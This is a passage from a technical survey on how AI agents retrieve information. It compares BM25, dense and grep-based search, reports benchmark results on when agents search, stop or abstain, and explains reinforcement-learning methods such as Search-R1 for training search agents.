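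Even with the collection reduced to the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding model still found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 documents at once. BM25 lost its advantage when the documents used synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Its score fell by more than 89%, while a leading embedding model's score fell by 39%.

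The theorem does not fully explain these failures. The optimiser could represent every pair among the 46 people with 12 numbers per vector, while the failing models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Their vectors were large enough but poorly used, which points to a problem with how the models learn from language. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that other weaknesses of the architecture may be involved. Their proof also requires every possible combination, most of which nobody will ever search for. The results still give developers a good reason to test a dense retriever on their own questions and to keep a keyword index beside it.

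### Testing the retriever and the agent separately

When an agent searches the live web, a wrong answer could come from the model or the search engine, and the web may change before anyone repeats the test. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed collection of documents so that researchers can change the retriever and the model separately. It builds on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI's o3 model looked for pages that supported each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones.

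This process left 830 questions. To add distractors, which are pages that look relevant but do not help, the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, then collected pages that Google returned for them. The final corpus has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 76 distractors and 6.1 documents with necessary evidence, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

The agents received five results per search. These are some of the scores with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever:

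| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Searches, BM25 | Searches, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The better retriever improved every model's accuracy over BM25, and most models also searched a little less. GPT-5's accuracy rose 14 points with 1.5 fewer searches per question. Its extra searches with BM25 did not make up for the poorer results. Accuracy also varied greatly between models using the same retriever, partly because some stopped searching much sooner. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, despite instructions to use the search tool.

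To estimate how much models could still gain from better retrieval, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents for each question. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to find the documents with the dense retriever. Given the same documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly. Both models could usually answer correctly from the evidence but had trouble finding it. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may search more persistently. Chen and colleagues also suggest training retrievers for agents, whose queries may differ from the ones people write.

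To save tokens, the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, which limited the models' accuracy. A relevant page could appear in the results with its answer cut off. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer had it in the first 512 tokens. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

### Searching files directly

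An agent that can run commands on a computer may not need a retriever. The standard command `grep` prints every line of a file that contains a given string or pattern, and commands can be chained so that each filters the output of the one before:

```
grep -rn "Ashdown" contracts/ | grep "2014"
```

The first part prints every line in the contracts folder that contains "Ashdown", along with its file name and line number. The second keeps only the lines that also contain "2014". An agent could then open one of the files and read the text around the match.

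In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term direct corpus interaction for letting an agent search the document files with shell commands instead of a retriever. On all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% correctly with a dense retriever and 80.0% with direct file access, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. With file access, the agent relied mostly on chained searches, pattern matching, and short looks at the surrounding text. Only about 9% of its shell commands read a whole document.

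The two agents differed in more than their search method. The agent with file access ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the other ran in the benchmark's official pipeline, whose standard search tool cuts off long documents. Some of the 11-point gain may come from the better harness or from being able to read further. A smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano helps narrow this down. On 100 questions, the model scored 45% with the dense retriever and 61% with only `grep` and a file-reading command, which took about the same number of tool calls and cost less. Full command-line access raised the score to 73%, but took nearly twice as many calls and cost twice as much as the dense retriever.

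To explain the gain, Li and colleagues defined two measures. Coverage is the share of a question's answer-bearing documents that appear anywhere in the agent's trajectory, the full record of its run. Localization measures how closely the agent narrowed its view within those documents. If $M$ is the set of relevant documents that appeared and $D^*$ is the full set, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M|}{|D^*|}, \qquad \text{localization} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{d \in M} \max_{s}\left(1 - \frac{\log a_s}{\log b_d}\right)$$

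where $a_s$ is the length of an extract $s$ from document $d$, and $b_d$ is the length of the whole document, both in segments of a fixed number of characters. An extract of one segment from a document of 100 scores 1. Ten segments score 0.5, and the full document scores 0.

With direct access, GPT-5.4 nano found 28.0% of the relevant documents, compared with 56.7% with the dense retriever. It found at least one relevant document about as often (70% against 74%), and its localization score was much higher (48.4 against 21.7 out of 100). Li and colleagues conclude that the agent gains by examining a good document closely, even if it finds fewer relevant documents.

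The localization score is weaker evidence than it looks because its formula uses only the length of an extract. A short extract scores well even when it omits the answer, and `grep` prints short extracts by design. Accuracy was 73%, but only 70% of questions had any relevant document on record, so at least three correct answers came from memory, other documents, or evidence that the measure missed.

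The errors of the Sonnet agent with the dense retriever support the explanation more directly. This agent got 176 questions wrong that the agent with file access got right. In 59 of these cases, the retriever had returned every document containing the answer, and in another 83 it had returned some of them. Better ranking would have done little for the 59 cases, but a tool for looking inside the documents might have helped.

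Direct search became much less effective as the collection grew. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages and tested the Sonnet agent on 100 questions. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and raised tool calls per question from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, with 122 calls per question, and 20 runs hit the limit on tool use. A pattern that matches 30 lines in a small collection may match hundreds in a larger one, and `grep` doesn't put the best ones first.

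Enlarging the corpus hurts retrievers less than it hurts an agent using `grep`. When Chen and colleagues expanded the same corpus to 9.8 million documents, about 98 times its original size, the dense retriever's recall@5 for evidence documents fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. BM25's rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. Recall and an agent's accuracy are different measures, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but this roughly hundredfold increase hurt retrieval less than a fourfold increase hurt the `grep` agent.

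The difficulty also depends on the questions. On six sets of factual questions about Wikipedia, the Sonnet agent averaged 83.0% with direct access to 21 million short passages, roughly four times as much text as the original BrowseComp-Plus corpus. Those questions often name a person or place that `grep` can look for, and the model may have known many of the answers already. BrowseComp questions describe their subject through indirect clues, which leave the agent guessing at what to type. (The best competing agent averaged 52.3% on the Wikipedia questions, but it ran on a model with 14 billion parameters, so that gap reveals little about the search method.)

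### Grep and vector search in different harnesses

In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared `grep` with dense vector search on 116 questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot. They tested ten combinations of model and harness, five with their own harness, Chronos, and five with the command-line agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When results went straight into the model's context, `grep` scored higher in all ten, by margins ranging from less than two points to 23.

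That order changed when the harness saved the results to a file and gave the model only the file's location, which keeps long results out of the context until the model opens the file. Vector search then scored higher in five of the ten combinations. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% with `grep`, or 44 fewer correct answers out of 116, even though the search method and the conversations were the same. Sen and colleagues suggest that the extra steps of finding, opening and using the file caused the failures, but they did not trace individual runs to confirm this.

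`grep` led in all ten combinations, but the five that used Chronos did not test it alone. Chronos put the top 15 vector results into the context at the start of every run, including the runs labelled as `grep` only, so those five combinations compared vector search with and without `grep`. The other five did not have this problem.

A second experiment in the same paper casts more doubt on the result. Sen and colleagues varied how many unrelated conversations surrounded the relevant ones, with the largest setting using the full history, as in the first experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, using `grep`, scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second under what appear to be the same conditions. The difference is 20 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper does not explain it. With the full history in the second experiment, vector search scored higher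 in five of the nine combinations with results for both methods.

The task also favours exact matching. Each question came with only 39 to 66 past conversations, and many of the answers were dates, counts or preferences that the user had stated outright. These results suggest that `grep` can compete with vector search on small collections like these, and that the harness matters a good deal. With `grep` results placed directly in context, Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code, a larger gap than most of those between the two search methods.

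Tamang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on the Gujarat accounts by giving the same agent two sets of tools. The agent answered 27.5% of the 51 questions correctly with vector search, and 58.8% with `grep`, an outline of the document and a command for reading chosen lines. Repeated searching alone therefore did not make up for the weakness of vector search on these tables.

However, a single keyword search with BM25 scored 51.0%, and the difference from the better agent was well within what chance could produce. The search cost 2 cents per question, compared with nearly 6 for the agent. The single-search dense retriever improved from 15.7% to 35.3% when the researchers tuned its settings, but it still trailed the agent. All the results come from one document and one model. Tamang and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, and during the study they added some in areas where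 they knew vector search was weak.

### Choosing a search method

Hybrid retrieval is a sensible starting point for a large, mixed collection, and Tang and colleagues describe it as a robust default. It requires two indexes and some tuning, so a developer should check that it works better than either retriever alone. BM25 may be enough when people mostly search for names, reference numbers or exact phrases. Dense retrieval is more useful when they describe things in their own words, as customers do when they report a fault without knowing what the broken part is called.

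A reranker is worth the extra delay if the right passage is often in the first fifty results but rarely in the first five. If the passage is usually missing from the first fifty, the developer needs a better first search or a different way of splitting the documents into passages. For financial tables, keeping the headers in the same passage as the figures may help more than changing the retriever.

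Direct file search suits a folder of code or case files that changes daily, because nobody has to rebuild an index after each edit. It works best with a capable model, a modest collection, and questions that contain distinctive words. In a collection of millions of documents, an agent can use an index to find a promising document and then search inside it, much as AgenticRAG does with `search` and `find`. For the Ashdown question, `grep` could find the supplier's name in seconds, while a dense retriever would be more likely to find the notice about the new procurement director.

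## When to search, what to ask and when to stop

Even with a good retriever, an agent must decide whether to search, what query to write and when to stop. Researchers call it under-searching when the agent skips a search it needed, and it may then answer from outdated memory. Over-searching is when the agent looks up something it could have answered correctly without searching, or keeps searching after more results have stopped helping.

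### Whether to search

Early methods relied on the model's confidence. FLARE has the model draft its next sentence and checks the probability of each token. If any probability is below a threshold, the system searches with the draft as its query, and the model rewrites the sentence. Self-RAG instead trains the model to produce a special token that triggers retrieval. Tang and colleagues describe Rowen, which gives the model the same question in several wordings and languages and searches if the answers are inconsistent.

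All of these methods can miss a fact that has changed. A model that learned in training who runs a company may still name that person confidently a year after they left, even when the question is reworded or asked in another language.

Whether a search is necessary also depends on the model, since a large one remembers more than a small one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models answer 817 factual questions ten times each without tools. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted it as one the model needed to look up. With a search tool available, the models searched for only 26% to 43% of the questions they needed to look up, and for 17% to 34% of those they did not.

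Cheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict which questions needed a search. When they used it to force or block the search call, the share of wrong decisions fell from 30% to 20% for one model and from 29% to 16% for another. They conclude that the models often recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it. "Recognise" may be too strong, because a classifier can detect a signal that the model doesn't use. The improvement doesn't depend on that interpretation, but the evidence covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

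Some commercial products are much more selective. In a preliminary study, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five products 400 multiple-choice questions. Half concerned well-known facts and half concerned news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training had ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for just 20% of the news questions. It was right 38 times out of 39 when it did, but for most of the rest it chose "not enough information" without trying the search tool. (Faults in the test software made the search results for the other two products unusable.)

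The wording of the questions explains part of this selectivity. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue such as "2025" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 well-known ones. Without a cue, GPT-5 mini's search rate on news questions fell from 98% to 82%, and Grok's from 99% to 77%. People often ask questions that need a current source without including a time cue, such as "Who heads the World Bank?"

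Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, found more under-searching when they tested ten models on 4,097 questions about public services and rules in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question had eight options, and a model had to pick exactly the right ones. These are six of the ten:

| Model | Searched, federal questions | Searched, local questions | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
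| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 85.5% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 93.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 19.1% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | over 99% | over 99% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 28.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | over 99% | over 99% | 45.5% |

Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. The models that searched selectively used search more often for local questions, which their training data probably covers less well.

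To find out why models failed, Liu and colleagues gave each one the correct government page for the questions it had got wrong. In 34.5% of failures, averaged over the ten models, the model had not searched at all but could answer once it had the page. In another 37.6% it had searched without finding the page. More searching would probably fix fewer than 34.5% of the failures, because some of the extra searches would miss the page too.

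Searching every time does not guarantee accuracy either, as the two Claude models show. Access to search raised accuracy by 10 points on average, but Gemini 3 Flash scored lower with it (62.4%) than without it (66.5%).

A model can also search needlessly and fail to search when it should, all in the same run. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual steps of Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search. The model could have answered 27.7% of its queries from memory, and 34% of the steps it took without searching contained an error. Some of those errors may come from poor reasoning, which a search would not have prevented. Training can encourage needless searches. In *SAAS*, a 2026 paper on over-searching, a model rewarded only for correct final answers came to search by default.

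### What to ask

A user's question often makes a poor search query, so a system can reword it, add related terms, or split it into smaller questions. In a method called HyDE, a model invents an answer and the retriever looks for passages that resemble it, since a document usually looks more like an answer than like a question. But if the invented answer names the wrong year, the search may return passages about that year.

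An agent can also change its query after poor results, and some agents do this much better than others. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same harness and retriever. GLM 5.1 found 78.7% of the documents containing the answer and got 74.1% of the questions right, with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b found 52.0% and got 38.0% right, with a median of 33. The difference probably comes from the queries, since gpt-oss-120b found less despite searching more.

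Liu and Zhu scored how similar each query was to the previous one by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across both. They counted a score of 0.85 or more as a repeat and a score below 0.25 as a new angle. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, repeated itself in 5% of its moves, and GLM 5.1 almost never did. The share of new angles did not distinguish good agents from bad ones. The measure is crude, though. If an agent searched for "head of purchasing June 2014" and then "procurement director 2014", the second query would count as a new angle, although only the wording had changed.

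One question asked for the bird of a US state, which it described through clues such as a border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 settled early on Uttarakhand in India and interpreted the remaining clues to fit, making 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states one at a time and reached Idaho in 37. On another question, Kimi made 90 searches based on one guess after another, while GLM identified a key person and found the answer in 37 searches. Committing early saves effort when the first guess is right, but the agent still needs to check that guess against every clue.

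Sending several queries at once also seems to help. GLM 5.1 averaged 1.87 queries per round of searching. Across the six agents, sending more queries per round was associated with slightly higher accuracy on the same questions.

Agents can also open a web address from memory without searching first. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not come up in its earlier searches. Most other systems stayed below 5%. Remembered addresses failed to open more often than addresses from search results, because the model had invented the address or the site blocked automated access.

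### Why a second try may not help

Suppose a question takes three searches, each of which depends on the one before, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The chance that all three succeed is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

or about 51%. If the agent can retry each failed step once, and the retry has its own independent 80% chance, a step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. The chance for the whole chain rises to

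$$0.96^3 \approx 0.885$$

or about 88%.

Real retries are not independent, because the same model writes the second query, often with the same misunderstanding, and sends it to the same retriever over the same documents. Suppose that 10% of steps are impossible because the document is missing or uses terms the model never tries. For the average to remain 80%, the other steps must succeed 89% of the time on the first try. One retry then raises the average success rate per step to $0.9 \times (1 - (1/9)^2) \approx 0.889$, and that of the three-step chain to only 70%. Even unlimited retries could not raise the chain's success rate above $0.9^3$, or 73%.

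The agent also has to notice when a step has failed. If it mistakes a contract's renewal date for the date of the original contract, it will go on to the next step without retrying.

Searching longer helped little in the BrowseComp-Plus runs. Liu and Zhu found that agents never retrieved a document containing the answer for between 14% and 40% of questions, depending on the agent, however long they searched. When an agent did find such a document, it usually found it early.

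### When to stop

Between 77.5% and 93.6% of the searches in those runs, depending on the agent, added no relevant document to the ones already found. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, and a limit of 40 at least 97%. These estimates assume that an agent forced to stop early would still give the same answer, which is optimistic if the agent used the later searches to rule out other candidates.

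Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, probably because the agent kept searching for something it could not find. Stopping these runs earlier would save money but would not correct their answers.

A fixed limit treats easy and hard questions alike. Ideally, an agent would stop when it has enough evidence, or when its results show that the source is useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested the second case with a search tool that they could deliberately break to make it return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. Each agent had eight actions per question. After each result, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful.

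The models called the broken tool's results useless at least 97% of the time, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right from memory.

The original instructions left out the limit and the fact that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so it could have been reasonable for the agents to continue. Adding this information changed when the agents stopped more than why they stopped. Three small models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models roughly doubled their calls to the broken tool and did no better. A written rule to answer after five useless results had a partial effect on some models and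 none on others.

Enforcing the rule worked better. Once the model had judged five results useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. Over a mix of working, broken and recovering tools, this raised Haiku's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 already based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Its success rate rose from 63.2% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance.

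These questions were about facts in Wikipedia, which the models had a fair chance of answering from their training data. No model could answer that way who ran purchasing when the firm signed with Ashdown Paper, so for that question the harness should make the agent report that it found nothing. The threshold of five would also need adjusting, because the tools in this test either recovered within three failures or not at all.

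### Questions that have no answer

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the evidence does not allow one. It can also mean asking what the user meant or pointing out a false assumption. *AgentAbstain* (2026) explains that abstention is harder for agents than for question-answering systems because the reason to abstain may emerge only after the agent has used its tools, and by then it may have done something irreversible.

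Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how search affects abstention. The researchers, from Apple and Duke University, collected 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. They matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject. Nine models answered them with and without a search tool, which allowed up to ten searches of Wikipedia. The table gives the average results, with abstention measured on the unanswerable questions and correct answers on their matches:

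| Kind of unanswerable question | Example | Correct answers, without and with search | Correct abstention, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 40.7%, 60.2% | 65.0%, 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8%, 65.3% | 69.6%, 60.7% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8%, 80.6% | 27.7%, 22.0% |
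| All | | 55.5%, 68.8% | 54.7%, 47.7% |

Search made the models better at answering but worse at abstaining. The question about Georgia's capital was the hardest kind even without search, because it looks complete unless one remembers that Georgia is both a country and a US state. A search for either capital finds an answer, which makes the ambiguity easier to miss.

Most of the average fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly. For most of these models, the bigger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions whether or not they could search.

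Xie and colleagues also varied the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Correct answers rose most with the first search and levelled off at around seven. Abstention meanwhile fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy over both halves of the test was 57.4% with no searches, 60.9% with up to three, and 60.1% with up to 19.

Models abstained correctly at least 89% of the time when the search returned only documents suggesting that the question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer. People seldom write about questions that nobody can answer, so documents of the first kind made up only 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions.

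This comparison does not prove that the documents caused the models to abstain. A model may recognise a famous unsolved problem without reading any of the many pages that describe it as unsolved. When Xie and colleagues expanded the collection with ten documents per question stating that the question had no answer, average abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the added documents may have ranked too low to reach the models.

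All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may abstain more reliably. Claude Sonnet 5's partial success with the broken search tool is encouraging, but every question in that test had an answer.

### The cost of a correct answer

To compare the benefit of searching with its cost, Xie and colleagues defined Tokens Per Correctness (TPC). For a set of questions $D$,

$$\text{TPC}(D) = \frac{\sum_{q \in D} \left(g_q + \lambda x_q + \mu |S_q|\right)}{\sum_{q \in D} \text{Correct}(q)}$$

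where $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model generates for question $q$, $x_q$ is the number of input tokens, including retrieved text, and $|S_q|$ is the number of searches. The weights are $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\mu = 500$, so an input token counts as a quarter of a generated one and a search counts as 500. $\text{Correct}(q)$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, and 0 otherwise. A lower TPC is better.

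Two invented systems each handle 100 questions. The first makes one search per question, takes in 4,000 tokens and generates 300, which counts as $300 + 1{,}000 + 500 = 1{,}800$ tokens per question. If it gets 60 questions right, its TPC is $180{,}000 / 60 = 3{,}000$. The second makes five searches per question, takes in 20,000 tokens and generates 900, which counts as $900 + 5{,}000 + 2{,}500 = 8{,}400$. If it gets 70 right, its TPC is $840{,}000 / 70 = 12{,}000$. The ten additional correct answers take 660,000 more tokens, or 66,000 each, which may be reasonable for a legal search but not for questions about opening hours.

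TPC counts each search as 500 generated tokens, which looks too low. Xie and colleagues base this weight on prices of $0.60 per million generated tokens and $5 per thousand searches, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens. With the higher figure, the two systems would have TPCs of about 16,000 and 68,000. TPC also treats a wrong answer and an unnecessary abstention as equally bad, although a wrong answer about a medicine can do far more harm than "I don't know".

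In the main experiment, search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765, but the models made few unnecessary searches. On questions they handled correctly, six of the models averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but only about one extra search for every four questions.

### Prompts that encourage abstention

Xie and colleagues tried several remedies that require no training. They told six models that abstaining was acceptable, showed them examples of good abstentions, or had them first assess whether the question could be answered. The last row of the table covers the added documents.

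| Method | Correct answers | Correct abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Self-assessment before answering | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents saying there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three prompts improved abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered the cost, while correct answers fell by less than two points. This is a good trade when half of the questions are unanswerable, as they were here, but most real systems probably receive far fewer unanswerable questions. The examples raised abstention by 13.2 points and lowered correct answers by 1.8. If all errors count equally, the examples reduce total errors only when more than about 12% of the questions are unanswerable. A developer who considers a false answer worse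 than a needless "I don't know" could reasonably use them well below that share.

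## Training models to search

Training changes how a model searches by updating its parameters, which prompts and limits leave unchanged. Early training relied on imitation. WebGPT, for example, learned from recordings of people using its browser. Imitation requires people or a stronger model to produce many good examples, which seldom show how to recover from a bad search.

Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The model attempts each question, a program scores the result, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the output, and that calculation cannot pass through a search engine. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating the search engine as part of the model's environment.

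*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that imitation can improve a model's results on the benchmark it was trained for without improving its average on others. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own failed searches after a stronger model had corrected them. Its score rose from 44.8% to 63.1% on the benchmark they trained for, but its average on six others stayed at 37.0%. Reinforcement learning from that point raised the two figures to 80.6% and 44.5%.

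*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, reports better results for imitation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate 58,000 successful searches averaged 67.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 67.7 for one trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. With enough good demonstrations, imitation can therefore work about as well as reinforcement learning.

### Search-R1

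The usual reference method is *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The prompt instructs the model to reason first, then write either a query between search markers or its final answer between answer markers. The model writes until it closes a query or an answer. After a query, the program running the model inserts the top three passages from Wikipedia, and the model continues. If the model writes neither, the program adds an instruction to rethink. The run, called a rollout, ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

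Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x;R)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x;R)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is a run, $R$ is the search engine and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The first term is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages that movement.

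The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer matches the expected one exactly and 0 otherwise. If the expected answer is "Herbert Hoover", "President Hoover" gets a reward of 0. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for good queries, relevant passages or correct formatting.

To turn this reward into an update, the algorithm gives each token $y_t$ an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if the run went better than expected and negative if it went worse. The training objective for one run is

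$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced the run. The clip removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The mask $I_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the search engine returned.

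Consider a run shortened to six tokens, in which the model searches for the supplier Ashdown and answers with the year of the contract:

| Position | Token | Source | Mask | Effect of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | model | 1 | becomes more likely |
| 2 | Ashdown | model | 1 | becomes more likely |
| 3 | signed | search engine | 0 | no direct training |
| 4 | 2014 | search engine | 0 | no direct training |
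| 5 | answer | model | 1 | becomes more likely |
| 6 | 2014 | model | 1 | becomes more likely |

The fourth and sixth tokens are the same, but the model generated only the sixth. It still reads the fourth, and training makes it more likely to answer "2014" after that passage. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write the search result "signed 2014" itself, and after a wrong answer it would make the model less likely to write the passage, even if the passage was accurate. Retrieved text can also be much longer than the model's own, since three Wikipedia passages come to about 300 words and a query may have only five.

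Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask. The masked version did better on all seven question sets, averaging 43.1% compared with 34.3% for the unmasked version. Ordinary one-pass RAG scored 30.4%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason without search scored 27.6%.

The gain was smaller for models with 3 billion parameters. The best of them scored 33.6%, compared with 27.0% for one-pass RAG. One version scored only 8.8% on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions. A follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), added a reward for using the markers correctly, and the same model's Bamboogle score rose to 32.3%. The earlier low score was probably due more to trouble with the search format than to the difficulty of the questions.

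### Which search deserves the credit

An outcome reward scores the whole run and does not show which search helped. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model attempts each question several times. The advantage of run $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of five runs are correct, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct run gets an advantage of 1.22, and each wrong one gets −0.82. Every token the model wrote in a run gets that run's advantage, so training reinforces a pointless search in a correct run as much as the search that found the answer.

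A correct guess from memory also earns the full reward. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that the commonly used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. A model training with the Search-R1 method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 866 of them, some runs were right and others wrong, so training favoured runs that had probably guessed well. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods. When the researchers instead removed those questions from training, the choice of corpus changed scores by about a point at most.

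Rewarding the model for finding useful passages can give it more specific feedback. Jin, Yoon and colleagues tried this by adding 0.1 to the reward when a run ended in a wrong answer but had retrieved a passage containing the right one. Average scores fell in three of four comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 in the fourth. They concluded that the outcome reward already encourages good queries.

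This experiment tested only a crude form of the idea. For the question about who was president when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the first search has to find the date. A passage that gives the date but not Hoover's name would earn no bonus, even though it makes the second search possible.

Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), which Wang and colleagues describe in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, can reward that first search. After each step $t$, it measures how much the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer $a$ has changed:

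$$g_t = p(a \mid h_t) - p(a \mid h_{t-1})$$

where $h_t$ is everything in the context after step $t$. If the probability of "Herbert Hoover" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 once the model has the date, that search earns 0.4. Repeating the search would earn about 0. The last step gets the ordinary outcome reward, as *A²TGPO* (2026) explains in its account of the method. IGPO can therefore learn from a question even when every attempt fails. It needs the correct answer to calculate the rewards, so it works only in training, and each step requires an extra pass through the model.

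HiPRAG, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, instead checks whether each search was necessary. It gives the query to the model as a separate question, without search. If another language model judges that the answer agrees with what the agent concluded from its search, the search counts as needless. For steps without a search, a language model checks the facts and reasoning, and an error counts as a missing search. The total reward is

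$$R = A(1-\lambda_f) + \lambda_f F + \lambda_p\, A F\, \frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer, $F$ is 1 for a correct format, and $N_{\text{good}}$ is the number of the $N$ steps that pass the check. With $\lambda_f = 0.2$ and $\lambda_p = 0.4$, a correct, well-formatted run in which three of four steps pass earns 1.3. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, however sensible its searches were. HiPRAG checks individual steps but adds the bonus to the reward for the whole run, so it still does not single out the search that helped.

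With HiPRAG, over-searching fell to 2.3% of searches, from more than 27% in earlier systems. The test used the same kind of check as the reward, which may make the result look better than it is, and at best 29% of the steps without a search contained an error. HiPRAG's average accuracy of 67.2% is not comparable with Search-R1's 43.1%, because HiPRAG counts any answer that contains the expected words as correct.

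### Comparing the rewards

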